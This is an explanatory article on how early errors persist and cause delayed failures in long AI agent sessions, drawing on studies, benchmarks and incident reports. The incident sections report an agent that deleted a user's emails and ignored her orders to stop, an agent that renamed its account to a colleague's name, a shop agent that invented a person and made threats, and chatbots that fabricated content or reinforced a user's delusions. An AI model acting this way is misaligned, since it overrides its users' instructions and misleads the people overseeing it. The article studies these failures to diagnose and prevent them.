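# Delayed failures in long AI agent sessions: how early errors persist and how their causes are traced

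## What does a conversational agent carry from one turn to the next?

A conversational agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a user in conversation. Many current agents can search the web, edit files, send messages and update records as well as answer questions. A session is one continuous interaction with an agent, from the user's first message to the last. It is divided into turns, each consisting of a user message and the agent's reply. A turn can include many steps, because the agent may look something up, run a program and read the output before it replies. In a long session, an early mistake can go unnoticed and lead to a delayed failure, which is a wrong result that becomes visible many turns or steps after the mistake.

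For that to happen, something has to carry the mistake forward. The language model itself does not.

### The history

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and answering a request does not change them. Developers usually reach a model through an API, which accepts text from their program and returns the model's text. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as independent and stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude models, so the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. At turn 40, the program sends the messages and replies from turns 1 to 39 along with the new message, and the model produces its next reply from that text.

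This text, called the history, contains the user's messages, the agent's replies and the results of any searches or programs it ran. On some models it also contains reasoning the model wrote before its earlier replies. Both companies can store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to send it again, but the model still works from the earlier text. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a stored chain as input for each new reply (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes).

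The agent's own replies come back to it as input. The model has no separate memory of writing them, and it may not have written them, since Anthropic lets developers compose earlier assistant messages themselves. A wrong reply from turn 3 therefore looks the same as a right one at turn 4. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) gives the example of a stock-keeping assistant. At turn 7 the user reports that a warehouse has received 40 crates of a part, and at turn 8 asks how many crates it now holds. The model answers from a transcript that includes all its previous answers, "right or wrong and unflagged either way".

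A developer could instead send one of two inputs that Şenol defines for experimental comparison. The first is the user's messages alone, without any earlier replies, so the model has to work everything out again from what the user wrote. The second is an exact statement of the task's current state followed by the newest message, so the model depends entirely on whoever or whatever prepared the statement.

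The history can grow only until it fills the model's context window, which is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. OpenAI counts the model's output and reasoning towards this limit as well as the input. When a session approaches the limit, developers can use compaction, which replaces older history with a summary so that the session can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model writes the summary, either when the developer requests one or when the input reaches a set size, and recent turns can stay word for word. OpenAI offers a version that returns an encrypted item which people are not meant to read. In both cases the model continues from the compacted version and can no longer consult details that the summary left out.

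### A worked example

Suppose an assistant tracks an office budget of 20,000, and the user reports invoices as they arrive. The assistant adds each invoice to a running total, then approves it if the total stays within the budget and refuses it otherwise. At turn 3 the user reports an invoice for 4,500, but the assistant records 5,400. It makes no other mistake. The turns missing from the table are about other things.

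| Turn | Invoice | Amount recorded | True total | Assistant's total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | approved |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 3,000 | approved |
| 3 | 4,500 | 5,400 | 7,500 | 8,400 | approved |
| 12 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 10,100 | 11,000 | approved |
| 25 | 5,300 | 5,300 | 15,400 | 16,300 | approved |
| 39 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 18,900 | 19,800 | approved |
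| 40 | 700 | none | 18,900 | 19,800 | refused |

The refusal at turn 40 is wrong. True spending is 18,900, so the 700 invoice would bring it to 19,600, which is 400 under budget. But the assistant's total is 19,800, and adding 700 would bring that to 20,500, which is over budget, so refusing is the correct decision given that total.

Read alone, turn 40 contains a total, an invoice, a correct addition and a correct comparison. Turns 12, 25 and 39 look just as sound, since each correctly adds the new amount to the previous total. All the replies after turn 3 agree with one another. The only conflict between figures is in turn 3, where the user's message has 4,500 and the reply has 5,400. Şenol, who lists budget tracking among the typical uses of such assistants, writes more generally that after one early wrong answer, a model can generate every later reply consistently from the wrong state,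 with none of the usual signs of failure.

The length of the delay is largely a matter of chance. The assistant's total is 900 too high from turn 3 onwards, but this changes a decision only when an invoice fits the true remaining budget and not the recorded one. At turn 40, 1,100 is actually left but the assistant's count shows 200, so it would wrongly refuse any invoice above 200 and up to 1,100. It would have correctly approved an invoice for 150 and correctly refused one for 2,000. If the user had stopped at turn 39, the mistake would not have affected any decision.

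The assistant could correct the error at turn 40. The history still contains the figure 4,500 as the user stated it, and adding up all the user's invoices again would give 18,900. The error persists because the assistant continues from its own last total instead.

### The conversation and the assistant's interpretation of it

The example depends on the difference between what the user wrote and how the assistant interpreted it. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) formalize this difference in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* as the basis for a repair method called Loci. They call the assistant's accumulated interpretation its working state, which is what the assistant currently takes to be true about the task.

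Let 𝒳 be a finite set of things the user might want, and X the one the user does want. At turn i the assistant sends a message aᵢ and the user answers with uᵢ, so the history is

hᵢ = (a₁, u₁, …, aᵢ, uᵢ).

Each exchange narrows down what the user could want. Write ℓᵢ(x) = 1 if candidate x is compatible with what the user meant at turn i, and 0 if it is not. The true target always passes: ℓᵢ(X) = 1. The assistant has no direct access to ℓᵢ, however. It has to infer a constraint from the exchange, and the constraint it applies, ℓ̃ᵢ, may be a different one. Its working state is the list of constraints it has applied,

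Cᵢ = (ℓ̃₁, …, ℓ̃ᵢ),

and the candidates it still considers possible are those that satisfy all of them:

𝒳ᵢ = { x ∈ 𝒳 : ℓ̃ⱼ(x) = 1 for every j ≤ i }.

The errors that matter here are those with ℓ̃ᵢ(X) = 0, where the assistant's interpretation rules out the thing the user wants.

Morosini and colleagues illustrate this with a flight booking. The assistant asks what departure time works, and the user answers "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant misreads this and keeps only flights that leave before six, which removes the flight the user wants from the candidate set 𝒳ᵢ. Each further constraint can remove candidates but cannot add any, so later answers will not bring the flight back, however well the assistant interprets them. Every flight it can propose from then on is wrong. When the user rejects one, the rejection shows that the proposal was wrong but not which earlier interpretation caused the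 error.

The budget example fits the same scheme if the candidates are possible ledgers. The user's message at turn 3 is consistent only with ledgers in which the third invoice is 4,500. The assistant instead keeps only those in which it is 5,400, which excludes the true ledger 37 turns before the refusal. If the user protests at turn 40 that the 700 ought to fit, the protest gives the assistant equal reason to doubt every entry it has made.

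Few real agents keep an explicit list of constraints as the formal model does. An agent may write down part of its working state, such as a plan or a running total, but the rest is only implicit in the history, and a person investigating a failure has to infer it from what the agent did. The formal model also leaves out the possibility that a language model may go back to the user's original words and correct itself without outside help.

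### Changes outside the conversation

An agent's mistakes can also spread outside the conversation through tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model produces a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes into the conversation for the model to read. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Some tools only fetch information, but others send an email, write a file or update a record. The environment state is the resulting condition of the files, databases and accounts that the agent has acted on.

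Once an error is in the environment state, it can persist without the history. If the budget assistant had entered 5,400 in the company's accounting system, the entry would still be there after the session closed, and other people and programs would rely on it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyse a recorded run from a simulated software company in which both kinds of error occur. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent a message addressed to Alex to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Restarting from an earlier point would have removed the agent's assumption that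 Alex had received the question, which was part of its working state. But as Wang and colleagues point out, restoring the agent's own state would have left the account renamed, because the account name was part of the environment state.

The two can also differ when the environment is working correctly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a command to an operating system, is denied permission, and misses the error message. It then issues further commands that depend on a change that never happened.

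### Memory between sessions

The last place an error can be stored is persistent memory, the notes or records that an agent keeps and reads back in later sessions. In a typical arrangement, Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model sends requests to create, edit or delete files in a directory, the developer's program carries them out, and the model checks the directory before it starts a new task. Unlike compaction, which keeps one session going, persistent memory outlasts the session.

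Anthropic promotes the convenience of this to ordinary users in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user corrects a company's old name in one memory file, the name will be right in every later conversation. A saved mistake also carries over into every later conversation. If the budget assistant saves a note that spending to date is 19,800, the next session starts with the wrong total and without the user's message about the 4,500 invoice, the only text that could have corrected it.

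*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting state, contrasts them with agents that reset after every task. A reset discards everything the agent learned, including errors. Without a reset, a passing error can become a long-lived one, and a clean prompt does not help because the error is already stored. *StateWise* (2026) tested the effect of stored errors in a controlled experiment across 150 cases. Corrupting a single memory record, with everything else unchanged, substantially impaired the agent's work and induced unsafe actions. Deleting the record did less harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task.

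The budget assistant's mistake could be in the transcript, the accounting system and a memory file at the same time. Closing the session removes only the copy in the transcript, and correcting one copy doesn't correct the others.

### Error, failure and symptom

Tracing a failure to its cause requires separate words for the misread invoice, the refused payment and the user's complaint, which might all be called "the error" in everyday speech. Wang and colleagues borrow their terms from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the system is supposed to do. In the budget session, the misreading at turn 3 is the fault, the total that stays 900 too high is the error, and the refusal at turn 40 is the failure.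 Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, use "error" for the faulty step and "failure" for the final outcome. For most purposes this difference doesn't matter, because the faulty step and the wrong state it produces begin together.

A symptom is a sign of failure that someone notices. It may appear at the same time as the failure, as when the user objects at turn 40, or weeks later, as when the supplier asks about the unpaid 700. Not every error leads to failure. An agent that sends a malformed request to a tool, reads the error message and tries again has made an error and recovered from it. But some failures remain failures even if the agent later succeeds. For example, Wang and colleagues count disclosing private data without permission as a safety failure, whatever the agent's final answer.

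Zhao and colleagues measured how far apart these moments lie in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. The runs came from seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked and settled each one. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, the one that determined the eventual failure. It was around 12 for the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, and around 16 for the first observable sign of trouble. A better agent might have recovered later, and in some runs a warning appears while there is still time to act on it.

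Wang and colleagues found a similar spread in 88 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to symptom was 67 per cent of the run's length. These figures rely on labels from a language model that were not checked against human labels. Most of the runs were short, so the median distance was only five or six steps, compared with the 37 turns between the misread invoice and the refusal.

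## What have delayed failures looked like in deployed systems?

The delay between an error and the discovery of the resulting failure can have two parts. The error may take a long time to do any harm, as in the budget session, where every decision was right until turn 40. Or the harm may begin at once and go unnoticed, as when a program fails to make a backup in March and its owner finds out in May. Only the first kind of delay depends on what the agent carries forward from earlier turns, and reports of real incidents don't always distinguish the two.

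### Silent failures in a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most complete record, describing one person's AI assistant that has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. The assistant answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, maintains a collection of more than 1,000 notes, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as sending its owner an evening digest. Its main model is Qwen3-235B.

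Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing, or had failed, while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy. At least 28 times across these incidents, some part of the system held a sign of the error, but the sign never reached a person in a form they could act on. Wu divides the incidents into five classes according to how the error went unnoticed.

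| Class | Incidents | How the error escapes notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | 1 | Correct code meets unexpected behaviour on the production computer | A malformed character stopped the monitoring script for 7 days |
| Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | The code and its tests share an assumption that is false in production | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
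| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | One program discards the error, or several strip out its cause | An alert gave only a general error code, when the cause was an exhausted usage quota |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turns the error into believable false text | Error messages became a digest about an invented crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Someone omits an operational step, or a blocked tool returns output that looks normal | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

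One of the fabrications closely resembles the budget session. A watchdog, a program that checks whether other programs are working, sent the user an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had "received the system alert follow-up task" and told the user to change the Mac's privacy settings so that a scheduling program could read the whole disk. The user had not asked for this, and Wu judged the instructions to be fabricated.

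This failure was delayed because the saved alert did no harm until the model reread the history to answer a question. The history presented the alert as one of the model's own replies. Wu reconstructed the sequence and changed the system to tag alerts and remove them before the conversation reaches the model. The account is convincing because the model's answer mentions the alert, but Wu does not report testing it directly by asking the same question again with the alert removed.

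In another incident, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, which looked like an ordinary file for notes. But the software around the agent reserves that name. If the file contains any text, the software prompts the model to answer with a fixed code when nothing needs attention, then deletes the code from outgoing messages. The user got no reply to any message for 13 hours. The failure began with the first unanswered message and persisted because of the file.

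Throughout the 60-day backup failure, the Mac's security system was blocking scheduled programs from the external drive, so the last backup failed for the same reason as the first. The operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before finding the cause in the operating system's log. The security system had also been blocking their diagnostic tools, and the operators' software recorded the resulting empty output as normal. Wu reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, but these figures measure how long failures went unnoticed or unexplained, not how long the errors took to cause them.

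A person reading the assistant's output found about 70 per cent of the failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks found almost none, partly because Wu included only silent failures, which excludes any problem that a test caught in time. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them and could have given a partial warning of two.

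The study covers one system, and its two operators classified the incidents without independent reviewers. One operator was Claude, Anthropic's model, which also helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. The incident reports are public, so others can check the individual accounts, but the counts don't show how common each class is in other systems. The counts also leave out any failure that was still undetected when the study ended.

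### An inbox deleted after compaction

Wu's assistant runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. In February 2026, another OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems behave as intended. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident. Yue had told the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and according to Yue, the summary left out the instruction to wait.

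The agent then began deleting emails. Yue's screenshots show a message at 6:00 p.m. asking what it was doing, then "Do not do that" and two orders to stop within three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to discard everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) puts it at more than 200 emails and Goldman at the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete emails". According to TechBriefly, the agent later acknowledged violating Yue's instructions and saved a rule to its memory forbidding bulk email operations without approval.

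The screenshots are good evidence that the agent acted without permission and kept going after being told to stop. The role of compaction is less certain, because it rests on Yue's own explanation and she has not published the summary. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all those she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as adding, "Maybe I missed something." A lost instruction would explain why the agent started, but the orders to stop were new messages, so some other fault must have kept the agent from acting on them.

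If Yue's explanation is right, this failure developed late, and the weeks of successful trials could not have revealed it. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the instruction always stayed in the agent's history.

### Missing reasoning in Claude Code

Anthropic could trace a similar loss much more firmly because it had the code behind it. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so the reasons for each edit are available to the model on later turns. On 26 March 2026, the company released a change meant to make resuming a session after a break cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then keep all later reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug made the program clear earlier reasoning on every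 turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block.

As the agent kept working, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost its reasoning from the current turn. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A developer who left a session open over lunch could have seen these symptoms all afternoon, with nothing in the recent messages to explain them.

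Within a session, the failure developed after the break, and Anthropic also took time to find its cause. The company had been investigating complaints since early March, but the bug was one of three changes that lowered quality for different users at different times, which together looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

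The diagnosis is well supported because Anthropic identified the faulty code and the fault explains the symptoms, but the company has not published how many of the complaints came from each of the three changes. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

### False beliefs in an office shop

In the OpenClaw and Claude Code cases the agent lost text it needed, but an agent can also go wrong because it has added something false. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

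On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that a language model can't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

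Claudius then wrote notes about a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Staff saw the false claims at the time, so the sequence of events is clear, but its cause is not. Claudius defended the invented conversation with Sarah when challenged, so the invention affected what it did next. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the claims of being human, and it is unknown whether the invention also led to them. In a simpler case, Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic does not say when this began or who noticed.

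A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools for tracking customers and costs. The shop's finances improved, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that Claudius still built on claims it had not checked. During a vote to name a second agent, which was to be the shop's chief executive, a staff member said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Staff then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to reverse the decision. The steps from the unchecked claim to the wrong announcement are easier to follow in this case, although the staff were deliberately trying to mislead the agent.

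### Safeguards in long conversations

Some failures develop late without any identifiable early error. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI had little reason to invent this weakness. But it gave no figures and traced no individual case, so the cause could be length alone, an earlier bad reply or something the user wrote.

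*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of ChatGPT conversations with Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate depended on him. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so some of the failure was detectable in the messages, and part of the delay was in noticing it.

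In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models remained over 95 per cent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explained that its prepared tests for sensitive situations are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain undesired replies from past models, so a model has to depart from those replies to score well. On the mental health test, the August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.251 out of 1, the October version 0.944 and GPT-5.1 Instant 0.883.

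OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the company graded every reply, not only the last, in conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. On self-harm, 84.2 per cent of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies complied with policy, compared with 97.6 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 92.4 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3 for GPT-5.5 Instant. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The rates also average over all replies, so they don't show whether violations came late in the conversation, which was the concern in the August statement.

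A related problem arises when no single message shows that a user may be in danger or may endanger others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations of this kind rose by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others, but it does not give the starting rates. ChatGPT can now also carry short safety notes from one conversation to another. These notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some contain errors that could carry over into later conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further significant gains in recognising risk from the whole conversation. Such tests measure whether a model connects warning signs spread across a conversation, not whether it keeps to a rule it followed at the start.

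OpenAI reported a weakness of that second kind in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company wrote that its models were worse at remembering instructions when they worked alone for long periods, and that training one specifically to remember them kept its behaviour aligned for longer.

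## How is performance over many turns measured, and how much is lost?

Researchers measure performance over many turns by giving a model the same task with and without a conversation and comparing the scores. Incident reports cannot show how often long sessions fail, or whether a failed session would have gone better if it had been shorter. For the comparison in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions that normally fit in one message and revealed the pieces over several turns.

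### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and Hayashi call the method sharding and each piece a shard. One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take to have 60? Eight melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12, so the answer is five hours. The sharded version has five shards: the question of how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, the fact that the fight is with a sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the rate of melting.

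Each model received every task in three forms. The full form gave the original instruction in one message. The concatenated form listed all the shards as bullet points in one message. The sharded form gave at most one shard per turn, starting with the general aim. The concatenated form tests whether the rewording itself hurts performance. If a model does well on both single-message forms and badly on the sharded one, the loss comes from spreading the information over several turns.

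A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It receives all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that best fits the assistant's last message, and rephrases it without changing its content. For example, if the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulated user can reply with the target of 60. The assistant is not told that more information is coming. GPT-4o-mini also checks whether each of the assistant's replies contains a complete answer and, if so, extracts it for scoring. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the shards run out.

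An assistant that answers early can go wrong here. Once it knows the rate and the target, it can calculate three hours, but if the melting comes up last, it has to abandon that answer. However, the rules favor the sharded condition on tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, because the assistant can try several times and needs to be right only once.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same conversation can end differently. Laban and Hayashi therefore ran each instruction ten times per model and condition. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs of one instruction, each from 0 to 100, they calculate three quantities:

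- average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability measures how far a bad run falls below a good one. Both are averages over all the instructions.

Suppose a model attempts ten instructions ten times each. With full instructions it always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so P and A are both 90 and U is 0. With sharded instructions, its average, P, falls to 60. This could happen in different ways. The model might always solve six instructions and never solve the other four, which gives A = 60 and U = 0. Or it might solve three instructions in 6 runs out of 10, another six in 7 runs out of 10, and the last one never. Each of the first nine then has a 90th percentile score of 100 and a 10th percentile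 score of 0, so A is still 90 but U is also 90. In this second case, the model can still solve every instruction it could solve before, but not reliably.

The real results were much closer to the second pattern. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39 per cent lower in the sharded condition than in the full one. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same sharded instruction ended about 50 points apart. Scores in the concatenated condition were 95.1 per cent of those in the full condition, so rewording explains little of the loss.

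The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the experiment, show how much the loss varied by task.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Writing database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solving arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Writing captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
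| Summarising about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Stronger models did not clearly lose less. Models kept between 50.5 per cent (OLMo 2) and 66.1 per cent (Llama 4 Scout) of their score on full instructions. The two models that write out reasoning before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest. Setting randomness to its minimum cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions, but left it at around 30 on sharded ones, where a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

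On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first offered an answer in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Models may have answered early on different kinds of problem, so this doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures. But correct programs from sharded conversations were 27 per cent longer than those from full instructions, which suggests that parts of earlier attempts stayed in the code.

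### Fewer pieces and repeated information

Laban and Hayashi also tested whether the loss depends on the number of shards. They split 31 instructions into two to eight shards and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two shards, and finer splitting made little further difference. Sharding therefore measures the effect of information arriving after the model has started work much more than the effect of a session's length.

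Two variants repeat the user's information. In the recap variant, a final message restates every shard. In the snowball variant, every message repeats all the shards revealed so far. The figures are averages over four of the tasks.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

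The recap recovered about half of the loss, although a developer could not use it without knowing which turn will be the last. Its result is also good evidence that the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers, can lower performance. The final message contains the same information as the concatenated prompt, and the model has already had several chances to answer, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did on the concatenated prompt alone.

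All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now out of date. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the three conditions with ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. Their questions require several facts, most of which the system has to find by searching a collection of documents. In the sharded condition, answers were 11.7 per cent worse when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and 16.3 per cent worse when it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47 per cent.

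These losses are smaller than the 39 per cent in the earlier experiment, but the tasks differ and several of the ten models are small or old, so we can't tell from the comparison how much newer models have improved. Handa and Azad found that part of the loss can come from rewording. Some search methods returned worse documents when the question was reworded as a list of clues, even in a single message. In other cases, the search found the right documents over several turns, but the model failed to combine them. The search method that was most accurate on full questions also lost the most points in conversation.

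### Working code that later breaks

A sharded conversation ends as soon as the assistant gives a correct answer, so it cannot show whether later requests would break that answer. To test this, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models 542 small programming tasks and followed each with seven requests for changes, such as checking for invalid input, accepting numbers written as text, and storing earlier results to save time. After every turn, they reran the original task's tests to find what software engineers call regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

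Depending on the model, the programs for 40 to 73 per cent of tasks passed fewer of the original tests at turn 8 than at turn 1. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2 to 72.4 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 76.1 to 31.6 per cent. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the strongest models in the study, nearly half of the programs that had passed every test at turn 1 failed at least one at turn 8, though few failed them all.

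Most models had their largest drop in performance at turn 2 or 3, when the user asked for input checks and support for new kinds of input. Four of the researchers examined 384 failures and attributed 56 per cent to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21 per cent to lost context. The most common conflict was a new check that rejected input the program had previously handled correctly. Some losses were temporary. Qwen3 32B fell to 49.5 per cent at turn 3 but recovered to 66.5 per cent by turn 6, so measuring only the last turn would have missed part of the loss.

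These models are also old, and every task went through the same seven changes whether or not they suited it, so the percentages don't describe ordinary programming. But the lower scores can't come from harder tests, because the original tests stayed the same except for a mechanical change in how they called the program from turn 6 on.

### Forgotten facts, wrong versions and inherited errors

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used longer sessions and newer models. Its 68 data-analysis tasks were built from notebooks published on Kaggle, a site for sharing data and analyses. A session has about 33 turns, and on average the oldest result that a question needs is 11.3 turns back. In one analysis of Netflix's markets, the agent calculates scores at turn 12 and later applies a penalty to them. At turn 24, the user asks about the scores before the penalty.

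Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly (48.5 per cent), followed by GPT-5.4 (43.5), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41.6), Kimi K2.6 (39.7) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (32.0). Accuracy was nearly 47 points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 44.4 per cent on requests to set up something new, 32.2 per cent on requests to change a definition, and 22.2 per cent on requests to return to an earlier version.

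Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that arise only in long sessions. If the budget assistant from earlier forgot that the budget was 20,000, that would be a memory error. If the user cancelled an invoice and the assistant kept using the old total, that would be a state-management error, because it had the information but used the wrong version. The refusal at turn 40 is a cascade error, in which the work on the current turn is correct but starts from a wrong earlier result.

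Together, these three kinds of error made up from 52 per cent of wrong answers (for GPT-5.4) to 69 per cent (for Kimi K2.6). The rest were ordinary mistakes in coding, planning or reasoning. Cascade errors were the most common of the three and memory errors the least common, so better recall alone would not have prevented most of these failures. OpenAI's coding agent Codex assigned the labels, and people who labelled 200 cases without seeing its choices agreed with it on 81.5 per cent. The labels are still based on reading the record, because nobody corrected the earlier result and reran the later turn to test them.

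In a related experiment with GPT-5.4, Xu and colleagues cleared the agent's stored variables and results once during each session but kept the conversation. Sessions that had gone badly without the reset improved slightly, while those that had gone well became much worse. The reset may have removed wrong results in the first case and useful ones in the second. But some of this pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing, because the researchers grouped sessions by the same scores they used as the baseline, and a session that does unusually badly on one run tends to do better on the next.

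### Failed conversations as a single message

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice that a series of reasonable requests has become unreasonable. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees plans a partnership with a coffee shop. Over several turns, the owner adds 6 a.m. deliveries, a seasonal menu, a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the assistant has to point out that the bakery can't do all of this.

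Nine models passed between 42.9 and 59.6 per cent of the 490 scenarios, with Kimi K3 scoring highest. A model labelled ANTH-O-4.6, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, passed 58.8 per cent, and OAI-5.5, apparently GPT-5.5, passed 52.7 per cent. All nine models did well when they only had to keep track of changing requirements, but most did badly when they had to question the plan itself.

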